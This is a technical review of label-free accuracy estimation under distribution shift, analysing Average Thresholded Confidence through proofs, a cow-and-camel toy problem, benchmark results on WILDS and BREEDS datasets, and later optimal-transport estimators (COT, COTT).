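*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves for two classes that a perfect accuracy estimator would also reveal the class proportions. Suppose a classifier labels 300 of 1,000 target X-rays as pneumonia and 700 as healthy, and the perfect estimator gives its accuracy as 80% on the first group and 95% on the second. Then 240 of the first group and 35 of the second have pneumonia, or 27.5% of the total. Applying the same calculation to each group of X-rays with equal scores gives the true chance of pneumonia at every score, which is a perfect calibration. The paper also proves the reverse, that perfectly estimating class proportions or perfectly calibrating a classifier would give a perfect accuracy estimator. We therefore shouldn't expect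 to estimate accuracy under an arbitrary shift without labels, since nobody expects to find class proportions or calibrate a classifier under those conditions.

Under concept shift, the assumptions fail completely. Suppose a stricter definition of pneumonia changes the correct label of 8% of the X-rays but not the images, and the classifier had classified all of those X-rays correctly under the old definition. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, while ATC still estimates 90%. AC, difference of confidences and the disagreement between two networks also stay the same.

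People who use ATC rarely state which assumption they are making, but Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that these users are still making one. Experiments suggest that the method works in many settings because some condition holds there, and anyone who uses the method assumes that this condition will also hold for the next shift.

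### The condition ATC needs

For ATC it is easy to write the condition down. On the target as on the source, the number of predictions below t equals the errors minus the missed errors plus the false alarms. Dividing by the number of target predictions and subtracting the true error gives

estimated error − true error = share of false alarms − share of missed errors

ATC overestimates the error by the share of false alarms minus the share of missed errors, where both shares are fractions of all target predictions. This holds exactly, with no assumption about the classifier or the shift. If 12% of the target predictions are false alarms and 7% are missed errors, ATC overestimates the error by 5 points.

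An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grows. ATC is therefore consistent on a target exactly when false alarms and missed errors are equally common there. ATC sets the threshold so that they are equally common on the source, but it does not guarantee that they stay so after a shift.

Garg and colleagues present a "more general result" in their appendix, but it restates this balance. They don't derive the balance from properties of the shift, so a practitioner can't use the result to identify which shifts are safe. Checking the balance directly would require target labels, and anyone who had those could measure the accuracy instead of estimating it.

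AC's condition is calibration on the target data, which also takes labels to verify. ATC can be biased even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated there.

### How much separation matters

The balance doesn't require the threshold to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Whether separation still matters depends on how the shift changes the scores.

Let a be the share of correct predictions that score below t, and b the share of wrong predictions that do. For a true error of e, the estimated error is

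a(1 − e) + be = a + (b − a)e

Now suppose a shift makes the classifier wrong more often but leaves a and b as they were. In other words, right answers look as confident as before, wrong answers look as confident as before, and there are simply more of the wrong ones. On the source the estimate equals the true error, so subtracting the source version of the formula from the target version gives

estimated change in error = (b − a) × true change in error

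Suppose a classifier has a 10% source error and the threshold catches 60% of its errors. The missed errors are then 4% of all predictions, and the false alarms must also be 4%, which is 4.4% of the correct predictions. This makes b − a equal to 0.60 − 0.044, or about 0.56. If the error rises to 30% on the target, ATC captures only 56% of the increase and estimates an error of 21%. If the scores are random, b − a is zero and ATC captures none of the increase. For a shift of this kind, ATC is right only if the scores separate errors from correct predictions perfectly, with b = 1 and a = 0.

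For an imperfect score to work, a or b has to change by the right amount. Typically, correct predictions must lose confidence as errors become more common, so that new false alarms offset the errors that the threshold misses. This is plausible because blurring a photograph can lower the confidence of a prediction that stays correct. But requiring the change to be the right size is a strong condition that needs an explanation, and Garg and colleagues provide one only for a toy problem.

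### What is guaranteed on the source

There is one guarantee that needs no such luck, but it covers only fresh data from the source distribution. Proposition 2 of Garg and colleagues says that for n validation examples and any small probability δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|P_S[s(x) < t] − source error| ≤ 2 √(ln(4/δ) / (2n))

P_S and the source error are measured on the whole source distribution, not the validation sample. On the sample, the share of examples scoring below t equals the share misclassified by construction when no scores are tied. Each share can differ from its true value by chance, and the bound allows a difference of up to √(ln(4/δ) / (2n)) for each. The allowance for the source error is the standard one for an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes. The allowance for the share below t requires a stronger theorem that covers all thresholds at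 once, because t depends on the same sample.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, each allowance is about 1.5 points and the bound is about 3 points. With n = 1,000, the bound is 9.4 points. When errors are rare, the actual deviation is usually much smaller than the bound, which does not depend on the error rate.

Proposition 2 is a sanity check. It shows that fitting the threshold does no serious damage when the target has the source distribution, but it does not cover shifted data. Without a shift, one can skip the threshold and report the source accuracy, which the same kind of argument guarantees to within 1.4 points for 10,000 examples.

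### A toy problem in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues take their toy problem from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), a paper on why classifiers rely on misleading clues even when a reliable one is available. Its running example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which indicates the class equally well everywhere. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the class in the training data but may not elsewhere.

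In the toy version each feature is one number. The shape feature is positive for cows and negative for camels, and its distance from zero, u, measures how clear the shape is. Let u be uniform between 0.1 and 1.1. The shape is therefore always enough to identify the animal. The background feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier adds the two features with weights of 1 and 0.4:

output = 1 × shape + 0.4 × background

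The classifier predicts "cow" if its output is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The margin is the absolute value of the output, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). A larger margin always means a higher confidence, so thresholding the margin gives the same ATC estimate as thresholding the confidence.

For a cow on grass, the output is u + 0.4, so the classifier is always right, with a margin of at least 0.5. For a cow on sand, the output is u − 0.4, so the classifier is wrong whenever u is below 0.4, which happens for 30% of such cows. The same holds for camels with the backgrounds swapped, so all that matters is whether the background helps or misleads the classifier.

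Suppose the background misleads in 10% of the source photographs. The source error is 30% of that 10%, or 3%. ATC needs a threshold with 3% of all margins below it. None of the photographs with a helpful background have a margin below 0.5, so while t is under 0.5, all of that 3% has to come from the misleading group. That means 30% of the group must have a margin below t. A margin below t means that u is within t of 0.4, and since u is spread evenly over a range of length 1, the share is 2t. So t = 0.15, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.537. The misleading group then divides as follows:

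| Clarity of shape, u | Prediction | Margin | Outcome | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Wrong | 0.15 or more | Missed error | 15% |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | Wrong | Below 0.15 | Caught error | 15% |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Correct | Below 0.15 | False alarm | 15% |
| 0.55 to 1.10 | Correct | 0.15 or more | Accepted | 55% |

The threshold catches only half of the errors. It misses the worst ones, where the shape is so faint that the classifier predicts from the background with some confidence. But it also flags an equal number of correct predictions as errors, so the estimated number of errors is still right.

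If the background misleads in 90% of the target photographs and nothing else changes, the error rises to 30% of 90%, or 27%. The share of margins below 0.15 is also 27%, so ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of 73%. It would be correct for any other size of the misleading group, because the helpful group adds nothing to either the error or the share of margins below 0.15, and within the misleading group both are 30%. Difference of confidences, with these weights, estimates 84.5%.

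The shares a and b show how ATC does this with a mediocre threshold. Half of the errors fall below the threshold in both datasets, so b stays at 50%. But the share of correct predictions below it rises from 1.5% on the source to 18.5% on the target, because many more of the correct predictions come from photographs in which the background is evidence against the right answer.

### The general proof

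Garg and colleagues prove the result for any linear classifier that gives the shape a positive weight. Here w is the weight on the shape and v is the weight on the background, both assumed positive, and γ is the smallest value of u.

1. With a helpful background, the output points toward the true class with a margin of wu + v. The prediction is correct, and the margin is at least wγ + v.

2. With a misleading background, the signed output toward the true class is wu − v. The prediction is wrong when this is negative, and the margin of a wrong prediction is then v − wu, which is at most v − wγ.

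3. Raise a threshold from 0 to v − wγ. The share of the misleading group below it starts at zero and grows without jumps. By the end it includes all the group's errors, apart from any exactly at the endpoint, which have probability zero. Somewhere on the way, the share below the threshold must equal the group's error rate. Call that threshold t.

4. Since v − wγ is smaller than wγ + v, no photograph with a helpful background has a margin below t. So both the share of all photographs below t and the overall error equal the size of the misleading group times its error rate. This t is the ATC threshold.

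5. On the target the misleading group has a different size, but the shares within it are the same. The equality in step 4 still holds, so ATC gives the true error.

If the background weight is negative, the two groups swap roles. If the classifier makes no mistakes in the misleading group, both shares are zero and t can be zero. The proportion of cows to camels doesn't matter, because the two classes are symmetric.

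The proof works for any continuous distribution of u, not just a uniform one, as long as the distribution is the same in the source and the target. It also requires some misleading backgrounds in the source. If every cow in the source stood on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier would make no errors there, leaving nothing to set the threshold with, even though it could still be wrong 30% of the time once the backgrounds reversed.

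### Changing the range of shapes

Step 5 depends on the distribution of shapes staying the same, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail when it doesn't. Suppose the target photographs come from a foggy region where the shapes are never very clear, so that u runs only from 0.1 to 0.45. The classifier and the 0.15 threshold are unchanged. In the misleading group, the classifier is wrong when u is below 0.4, which covers 0.30 of the 0.35 range, or 86% of the predictions. ATC counts as errors only the predictions with a margin below 0.15, which are those with u between 0.25 and 0.45, or 57% of the group. If the background misleads in 90% of the photographs, the true accuracy is 23%, but ATC estimates 49%.

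Other ranges lead to different results:

| Range of u in the target | Misleading group: wrong | Misleading group: below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 1.10 (as in the source) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.10 to 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 to 0.55 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.10 to 0.45 | 86% | 57% |
| 0.10 to 0.35 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 1.10 | 18% | 35% |

Lowering the upper end to 0.55 keeps the estimate correct, because it removes only photographs that the classifier gets right with a margin above the threshold, and the false alarms and missed errors still balance. Below 0.55, the cut starts to remove false alarms but leaves the missed errors in place. From there on, the estimated error falls while the true error rises or stays at 100%. At 0.25, the classifier is wrong about every photograph with a misleading background, but ATC counts them all as correct. Raising the lower end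 of the range instead removes missed errors, so ATC underestimates accuracy.

These failures show that covariate shift isn't enough for ATC to work. Zang and colleagues, who study radar detectors, write that AC and ATC require covariate shift, and they have good reason to worry, since changes in radar clutter can alter the probability of a target given the signal. In every row of the table, though, the shape still determines the animal, so the label given the input never changes. Every target input also occurs in the source. Someone who knew the two input distributions could therefore recover the accuracy by re-weighting the source examples. The impossibility result doesn't account for ATC's failures here, because the accuracy is identifiable from information that ATC doesn't use.

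The estimate can also be right without covariate shift. If a new labeling rule makes as many wrong predictions right as right predictions wrong, the accuracy stays the same, and so does the estimate. But a user has no reason to expect this coincidence.

### How far the toy problem supports claims about deep networks

The toy problem shows that a threshold that misses half the errors can still track accuracy exactly through a large shift, for an understandable reason. It is limited evidence about deep networks, because some small departures from its assumptions lead to large errors.

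Label noise is the most worrying case. Suppose the classifier is the same, the misleading background appears in 10% of the source and 90% of the target, and the shapes have their original range again. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels in both datasets is still covariate shift, because the noise is the same in both. The source error rises from 3% to 7.7%, and most of the new errors are photographs with a helpful background and a large margin. The threshold has to rise to match the higher error, but the lowest margins all belong to the misleading group. At the new threshold of 0.47, 77% of that group falls below it, although the classifier is wrong about only 32% of the group. ATC therefore overcounts errors in the misleading group and misses errors in the helpful group. These mistakes cancel on the source, but the misleading group makes up 90% of the target, so ATC estimates an accuracy of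 30.7% there when the true accuracy is 70.7%.

Even with 1% of the labels flipped, ATC estimates an accuracy of 64.5% when the true accuracy is 72.5%. Large image datasets commonly contain some wrong or debatable labels, and in most real problems even the best features don't determine every label. A deep network may behave better than this two-feature classifier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

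A stronger spurious feature can instead make ATC overestimate accuracy. Suppose the target has more vivid backgrounds, with values of 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 1 and −1. A misleading background now contributes 0.6 against the right answer, so the classifier gets half of the misleading group wrong. But the margin is below 0.15 only for u between 0.45 and 0.75, which is still 30% of the group, so ATC's estimate of the error does not rise. Nagarajan and colleagues restrict the background to two values only in training and deliberately allow others at test time, but the theorem about ATC covers only changes in how often the same two values mislead.

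Nagarajan and colleagues made the toy problem easy on purpose, to ask why training fails even when the shape identifies every animal, has the same distribution everywhere, and is independent of the background within each class. They concede that an identical distribution of shapes may look unrealistic, since the types of cows and camels could vary from place to place, but note that training is easier to break without it. These simplifications strengthen their result, because a failure on an easy problem is harder to dismiss, but they weaken a theorem that says a method succeeds. The identical distribution of shapes carries the balance from the source to the target, and the noise-free shape keeps errors out of the helpful group.

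The theorem also takes the classifier's weights as given. In this two-feature problem, a classifier could ignore the background and make no mistakes, but Nagarajan and colleagues explain why training tends to produce one that uses it anyway. One reason is geometric and applies when training finds the boundary with the largest gap to the nearest example. Misleading photographs are rare in the training data, so the nearest of them is likely to be farther from the boundary than the nearest of the many helpful ones. Giving some weight to the background widens the smaller gap by evening out the two distances. With only two features and plenty of data, this effect would produce a weight much smaller than 0.4. Real networks have thousands of features and can rely on the background more heavily, but then their scores also depend on far more than one shape and one background.

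The theory suggests the hypothesis that ATC should work well when a shift mostly changes the proportions of groups already in the source, when each group keeps its own distribution of scores and errors, and when false alarms and missed errors balance within each group. The last condition is demanding because a single threshold has to balance every group whose size changes. For example, with two kinds of misleading background, one weighted at 0.4 and the other at 0.2, the first group needs a threshold of 0.15 and the second needs 0.05. If the threshold is 0.15, 25% of the second group falls below it, although only 10% of that group's predictions are wrong. The argument does not cover shifts that introduce new kinds of images.

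Garg and colleagues claim only that their analysis of toy distributions gives insight into when the method works. The analysis doesn't show that the balance holds for deep networks on real images, and it gives no way to predict the size of the error when the balance fails, so the case for using ATC on such networks has to rest on experiments.

### Theory since 2022

No later paper appears to have proved ATC consistent for a broader class of shifts, and most theorems since 2022 are about other methods. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and found that estimators other than AC either lack guarantees or have guarantees that rest on "highly specific assumptions".

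Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error their estimator reports, so the estimate can't be arbitrarily low when the classifier predicts the wrong mix of classes. The bound holds under the assumption that the target has the same class proportions as the source. They also propose a version that uses a learned threshold, an idea taken from ATC, and support it with experiments.

Garg, who led the 2022 work, and Rosenfeld changed the goal from estimating the error to bounding it from above. Their method trains a second, simple classifier to agree with the first on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The bound assumes that the true labels don't increase the first classifier's error by more than the second classifier's labels would. Without target labels, a user can't confirm this assumption or ATC's assumption that false alarms and missed errors are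 equal in number. But the bound's assumption concerns how complicated the true labels are likely to be, and someone who knows the problem can have an opinion about that in advance. It is hard to predict whether false alarms and missed errors will be equal at a new hospital.

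## The 2022 experiments and the gains over average confidence

Garg and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and compared ATC with earlier estimators on many shifted datasets to test whether false alarms and missed errors stay balanced in deep networks.

Garg and colleagues used DenseNet121, a 121-layer network, for most image datasets. They repeated those experiments with ResNet50, or with the smaller ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets. For text they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact pre-trained language model, and for MNIST digits they trained a small fully connected network. They trained each classifier four times with different random seeds. Each MAE below is an average over a group of target datasets and the four runs.

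### The target datasets

The simplest shifts are synthetic. Garg and colleagues used 95 corrupted copies of the test images for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and another 95 for ImageNet. The copies differ in the type and strength of corruption, but those for each dataset all show the same pictures, so they amount to far fewer than 95 independent tests.

The natural shifts on ImageNet were three re-collected test sets and a set of sketches. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a set of artistic renditions replaced the sketches.

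Other natural shifts came from field data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises from how people would really use a classifier. Garg and colleagues took four of them:

- FMoW contains satellite images with 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013, and the target images are newer. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy for two later periods, on all images and separately for each of five world regions.
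- RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, and the classifier has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The target images come from new experimental batches, which differ in details such as temperature and reagent concentration.
- Amazon contains product reviews, with the star rating as the label. The target reviews are by people who wrote none of the training reviews.
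- CivilComments contains online comments that are either toxic or not. The targets are groups of comments that mention particular identities, such as Muslim or female.

In the last test bed, the source and target contain different subpopulations of each class. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, merged similar ImageNet classes into broader ones and randomly divided the original classes between source and target. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. *BREEDS* first rebuilt the class hierarchy, because the existing one grouped words by meaning, which put umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". People who saw examples from the source lost little accuracy on the new subpopulations, but most of the networks lost more than 30%.

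The four such tasks are each named after their number of broad classes. Living-17 has classes such as "ape" and "bear", and Nonliving-26 has classes such as "fence" and "ball". In both tasks, each broad class has only two original classes in the source and two in the target. For each task, Garg and colleagues tested on new images of the subpopulations seen in training and on images of subpopulations the network had never seen. Both kinds of test included re-collected and corrupted images.

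### The gain over average confidence

The table gives the MAE in percentage points for average confidence (AC), disagreement between two networks, and the negative-entropy version of ATC. All the classifiers used temperature scaling fitted on source data, which doesn't affect disagreement.

| Target data | AC | Disagreement | ATC-NE | AC ÷ ATC-NE | Disagreement ÷ ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
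| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 6.55 | 3.87 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.84 | 5.74 | 2.72 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 4.84 | 6.03 | 4.47 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

ATC-NE has the lowest error in every row. The paper's main claim is that ATC estimates target accuracy 2 to 4 times more accurately than earlier methods, where a ratio of 2 means half the mean absolute error (MAE). This is a rough summary, because the ratios vary widely. Of the six ratios against AC, three are below 2, only the one for CIFAR-10 is between 2 and 4, and two are above 4.

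The ratio is also a poor measure of how useful the estimate is. On ImageNet's natural shifts, ATC-NE divides the error by 7.5, a reduction of 5.2 points. On Nonliving-26 it divides the error by only 1.6, which is a reduction of 11.6 points, but the remaining error of about 18 points is still too large for most purposes. If the true accuracy were 50%, an error of that size would mean an estimate of 68% or 32%.

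The ImageNet result is the most impressive. Three of the four test sets are re-collected and have fairly mild shifts, but an average error of 0.80 points over all four means the error on the sketches was at most 3.2 points. AC was much less accurate on sketches in the 2021 comparison by Guillory and colleagues, although their networks had no temperature scaling.

On FMoW, much of the gain comes from an unusually bad result for AC. Its MAE was 12.84, with a standard deviation of 12.06 over the four runs. One run with an error of about 31 points and three with errors of about 7 would produce roughly those figures. With ResNet50, AC's MAE on the same data was only 5.03, against 2.22 for ATC-NE. This ratio of about 2.3 is probably a better guide to the gain than 4.7.

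On FMoW, AC's error, averaged over the four runs, was larger than the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed, while ATC-NE's was much smaller. Koh and colleagues' DenseNet121 was right on 59.7% of held-out images from the training years and 53.0% of images from 2016 onward. It was right on 32.3% of the later images from Africa and at least 55.4% of those from every other region. Guessing 59.7% for the later images as a whole and for each region would have given an MAE of about 8 points.

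The shift on Amazon is small. Koh and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 74.7% on familiar reviewers to 71.9% on new ones, so using the source accuracy as the estimate would give an error of about 3 points. AC's error of 2.38 points barely improves on that. ATC-NE does better, with an error of 1.59 points, but no estimator could improve on the source accuracy by more than about 3 points here.

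On RxRx1, ATC has no clear advantage. AC's error is 0.37 points higher than ATC-NE's with DenseNet121, and 0.42 points lower with ResNet50 (5.21 against 5.63). These errors are also large relative to the classifier's low accuracy. Koh and colleagues report 29.9% accuracy on new batches, so an error of 4.5 points is about 15% of that accuracy.

### The gain over other methods

Garg and colleagues treat two-network disagreement as the strongest earlier method on many of the image datasets. They say ATC improves on it by more than a factor of 2 on the CIFAR datasets, but their own results show a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

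Disagreement fails badly on Amazon reviews, with an error of 17.87 points, probably in part because both networks start from the same pre-trained DistilBERT and may therefore make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues had expected pre-trained networks to disagree too rarely for this reason, but were surprised that pre-training often improved the match between disagreement and error on images. Star ratings are also partly arbitrary, which probably contributes to the error. In one five-star review, the reviewer complains that the color of the shoes fades quickly. Two accurate networks could easily agree on three or four stars for that review and both be wrong.

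Disagreement isn't always the best of the earlier methods, though. On FMoW, its error was 5.74 points, compared with 4.45 for difference of confidences and 4.31 for importance re-weighting. ATC-NE's error is lower than that of the best earlier method in each row, by a factor of about 7 on ImageNet's natural shifts and between 1.1 and 1.7 on the other five. This is a hard standard, because a user without target labels can't tell which earlier method will do best. ATC's more important advantage may be that it was near the top on every kind of data, whereas AC and disagreement each had at least one very bad result.

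### Subpopulations, seen and unseen

The toy problem suggests that ATC should have the most trouble with new kinds of images, and the BREEDS results are consistent with this. On Living-17, ATC-NE's error was 4.21 points for subpopulations seen in training and 11.39 for unseen ones. On Nonliving-26, it rose from 10.26 to 18.26. AC's error rose even more, from 10.46 to 26.11 on Living-17 and from 16.14 to 29.87 on Nonliving-26.

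A network that has never seen a Dalmatian can mistake it for another animal with high confidence. This is a missed error, and a false alarm won't necessarily offset it. The threshold can't account for these mistakes because the source validation set contains no Dalmatians either.

CivilComments is closer to the kind of shift that ATC handles well in the toy problem, a change in the proportions of familiar groups, because comments about every identity appear in training. ATC's error there was 7.14 points, better than AC's 11.03 but still large. The identity groups differ in toxicity as well as size. In the test data, about 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. A threshold that balances the two kinds of mistake over all comments won't necessarily balance them within each group.

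### The effect of calibration

Without temperature scaling, AC's error on ImageNet's natural shifts was 18.13 points. Scaling cut it to 6.02, a larger reduction than switching from calibrated AC to ATC-NE achieved. Comparing ATC with uncalibrated AC therefore greatly exaggerates the threshold's contribution. But ATC-NE had an error of only 2.06 points without temperature scaling, so it beat AC even when only AC was calibrated.

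Temperature scaling usually helped ATC too, and reduced that 2.06 to 0.80. On ImageNet's corruptions it had the opposite effect:

| Estimator on ImageNet corruptions | MAE before temperature scaling | MAE after |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 24.62 | 8.51 |
| ATC-MC | 3.34 | 2.53 |
| ATC-NE | 2.61 | 4.89 |

The reversal must come from predictions that changed places with the example that sets the threshold. For the MAE to rise by 2.28 points, the estimates must have moved by at least that much on average, so at least 2.28% of the target predictions crossed the threshold.

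A likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A temperature above 1 gives more weight to hundreds of unlikely classes, and negative entropy counts all of them. The effect on the score varies between images, depending on the spread of those classes' logits. The confidence is also sensitive to them, but this evidently did less harm.

On ImageNet, after temperature scaling, ATC-NE was better on the natural shifts, with an error of 0.80 against 2.17 for ATC-MC, but ATC-MC was better on the corruptions. It is therefore unclear from these results which score to use. Source data can't be used to choose between them for a new target, because both reproduce the source accuracy by construction.

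On CivilComments, which has two classes, ATC had the same error of 7.14 points with either score, before and after temperature scaling, as the mathematics requires.

### Giving difference of confidences some labels

Guillory and colleagues fitted a regression to the difference of confidences using labeled examples of shift, which ATC never uses. Garg and colleagues checked whether ATC could still compete with this regression.

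They used the BREEDS tasks. For each task they fitted the regression on labeled target datasets with the subpopulations seen in training, and tested it on datasets with unseen subpopulations. ATC-MC had no labeled target data at all. On Living-17, the fitted difference of confidences had an MAE of 13.26 points and ATC-MC had 10.22. (The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for this comparison.)

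On Nonliving-26 the regression had the lower error, 18.13 points against 19.37 for ATC-MC. So labeled examples of one kind of shift can make the older method better than ATC on another kind, but not reliably. The test is also deliberately hard on the regression. If the same fall in confidence goes with a larger fall in accuracy on unseen breeds than on blurred pictures of familiar breeds, a slope fitted on the blurred pictures will be too shallow. A developer who had labels for some unseen subpopulations could fit a better slope.

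### What the design leaves out

All the target datasets are large. The main FMoW test set has 22,108 images, and even the smallest identity group in the CivilComments test data has 3,500 comments. With so much data, sampling error is small, so the MAE mostly measures bias.

ATC's estimates are also noisy on small batches. The Amazon test data includes 75 reviews by each reviewer, and Koh and colleagues found that accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. If 72% of predictions score above the threshold in the long run, the share in a sample of 75 has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an estimate for one reviewer would have that much noise even if ATC had no bias. Garg and colleagues didn't test batches this small, but later studies did.

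They also report no variance or confidence interval for an individual estimate. The standard deviations over four seeds show how much the MAE depends on the training run, but a hospital with one classifier and one set of X-rays can't use them or the MAE to determine how far off its own estimate might be. The MAE also doesn't show the direction of the error, which matters because for most users an estimate that is 10 points too high is worse than one 10 points too low.

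The paper also has no table of calibration error on the source and target data. Such a table would show whether AC did badly because temperature scaling failed on the source or because calibration broke down under the shift. It would have helped explain the four FMoW runs, where the problem might have been a bad temperature in one run.

The WILDS datasets are a poor test of whether an estimator predicts drops in accuracy that don't occur. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift substantially reduced performance on the measure they chose, such as accuracy in the worst region. They left out, for example, driving images from different locations, because standard models performed almost as well on them after the shift.

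The 2022 experiments used networks that were already a few years old, such as DenseNet from 2017 and DistilBERT from 2019. Garg and colleagues did not test large language models or large image-and-text models, which have different training data, different patterns of confidence and often no fixed list of classes. Lu and colleagues re-ran ATC in 2023 on a partly different set of shifts.

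## Shifts that break the method, and the repairs proposed since 2022

Averages over many datasets can hide very large errors in individual estimates. When Lu and colleagues plotted each target dataset from Nonliving-26 separately, they found some on which ATC estimated an error of about 10% while the true error was close to 100%. ATC's bias is the share of false alarms minus the share of missed errors. These datasets had hardly any correct predictions, and so hardly any false alarms, which means about 90% of the predictions on them were missed errors.

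ATC is unreliable when accuracy is very low. If a classifier is wrong on every input, ATC is right only if every score falls below the threshold, but networks under shift often stay confident, which makes ATC overestimate accuracy. Researchers have since identified several kinds of shift in which too many errors score above the threshold, and have proposed repairs that each require an additional assumption.

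### Confident predictions in the wrong classes

Lu and colleagues link the largest underestimates to predictions that pile up in the wrong classes. Suppose half of the new hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, but the classifier labels 80% of them healthy and 20% pneumonia. Pseudo-label shift is the distance between the predicted and the true class proportions:

pseudo-label shift = ½ × sum over classes of |predicted share − true share|

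Here the pseudo-label shift is ½ × (30 + 30), or 30 points. This is the smallest share of predictions that would have to change class to restore the true proportions. Correcting every wrong prediction would restore them, so the true error must be at least 30%. It can be much higher. If the classifier labels 100 healthy patients sick and 100 sick patients healthy, the predicted proportions are correct and the pseudo-label shift is zero, even though 200 predictions are wrong.

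ATC ignores which class a prediction belongs to. If a classifier predicts "healthy" too often and is confident in the excess predictions, ATC counts those errors as correct, and they can't be detected from the scores. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, Lu and colleagues found that the errors of average confidence (AC) and two-network disagreement both grew with pseudo-label shift. They didn't plot this relationship for ATC, though a later radar study examined ATC's estimates in the same way.

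### Assigning labels in fixed proportions

Computing the pseudo-label shift requires the target's true class proportions. These are unknown, so Lu and colleagues assume they match the source's. Their estimator, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability.

Imagine a stack of cards with one class name on each. There are as many cards as target images, and the classes appear in the source proportions. COT gives each image one card. The cost of giving an image a card is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the class on the card. (Lu and colleagues define the cost as the largest gap between two vectors, which comes to the same thing.) COT finds the arrangement with the lowest total cost, and then:

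estimated target error = average cost of the assigned cards

If COT could assign any number of images to each class, each image would get its predicted class and contribute one minus its confidence to the average, so COT's error estimate would equal AC's. Limiting the number of images per class can only raise this estimate, so COT never estimates a lower error than AC.

Suppose half of the patients in the source data have pneumonia, and the classifier labels ten X-rays. It predicts "healthy" for eight of them, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85, and "pneumonia" for two, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. AC estimates an error of 6.3%. COT must match the source proportions, so it can assign only five "healthy" labels, and three of the eight images must be assigned "pneumonia" instead. Choosing the three least confident images keeps the total mismatch smallest,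 and they contribute 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85. The total over all ten images is 2.97, so COT estimates an error of 29.7%.

The thresholded version, COTT, uses ATC's idea and counts the costs that reach a threshold instead of averaging them. The threshold is set so that this count reproduces the source error on the validation data. If the validation predictions already have the right class proportions, every validation image gets its predicted class and the rule is the same as ATC's, so a confidence threshold of 0.80 becomes a cost threshold of 0.20. On the ten X-rays, ATC would then estimate an error of 0%, because every confidence is above 0.80, while COTT would estimate 30%.

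Lu and colleagues give two reasons for thresholding. A few extreme costs can distort an average, and many images have a cost near zero even on datasets where the classifier does very badly, which pulls the average down.

They prove that, if the class proportions stay fixed,

COT's estimated error ≥ ½ × pseudo-label shift

The theorem holds because the share of images that must take a card other than their predicted class is at least the pseudo-label shift, and each of these images has a transport cost of at least 0.5. The cost is that high because a class that isn't the classifier's first choice has a probability of at most 0.5. The factor of one half can't be improved in general, but it understates the cost for an overconfident network. If the network gives its first choice a probability of 0.95, a different card has a cost of at least 0.95, so COT counts it as almost a whole error. The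 theorem doesn't cover COTT, but the same reasoning gives a stronger result when COTT's threshold is 0.5 or lower. COTT then counts every image that takes a different card as an error, so its estimate is at least the full pseudo-label shift.

However, COT and COTT count a real change in class proportions as error. Suppose pneumonia rises from 5% of X-rays at the old hospital to 30% at the new one, and the classifier gets every X-ray right. COT matches the new predictions to labels in the old hospital's proportions, so a quarter of the images must still be matched to the wrong label. It therefore estimates an error of at least 12.5%, and close to 25% if the classifier is confident.

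### How much the fixed proportions help

Lu and colleagues compared both methods with ATC on eleven benchmarks, using temperature scaling and three training runs per classifier. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for some of these benchmarks.

| Target data | AC | ATC-NE | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.10 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.83 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
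| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.50 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Nonliving-26, seen subpopulations | 19.25 | 9.69 | 7.06 | 3.34 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 5.21 | 6.86 | 3.25 | 5.82 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

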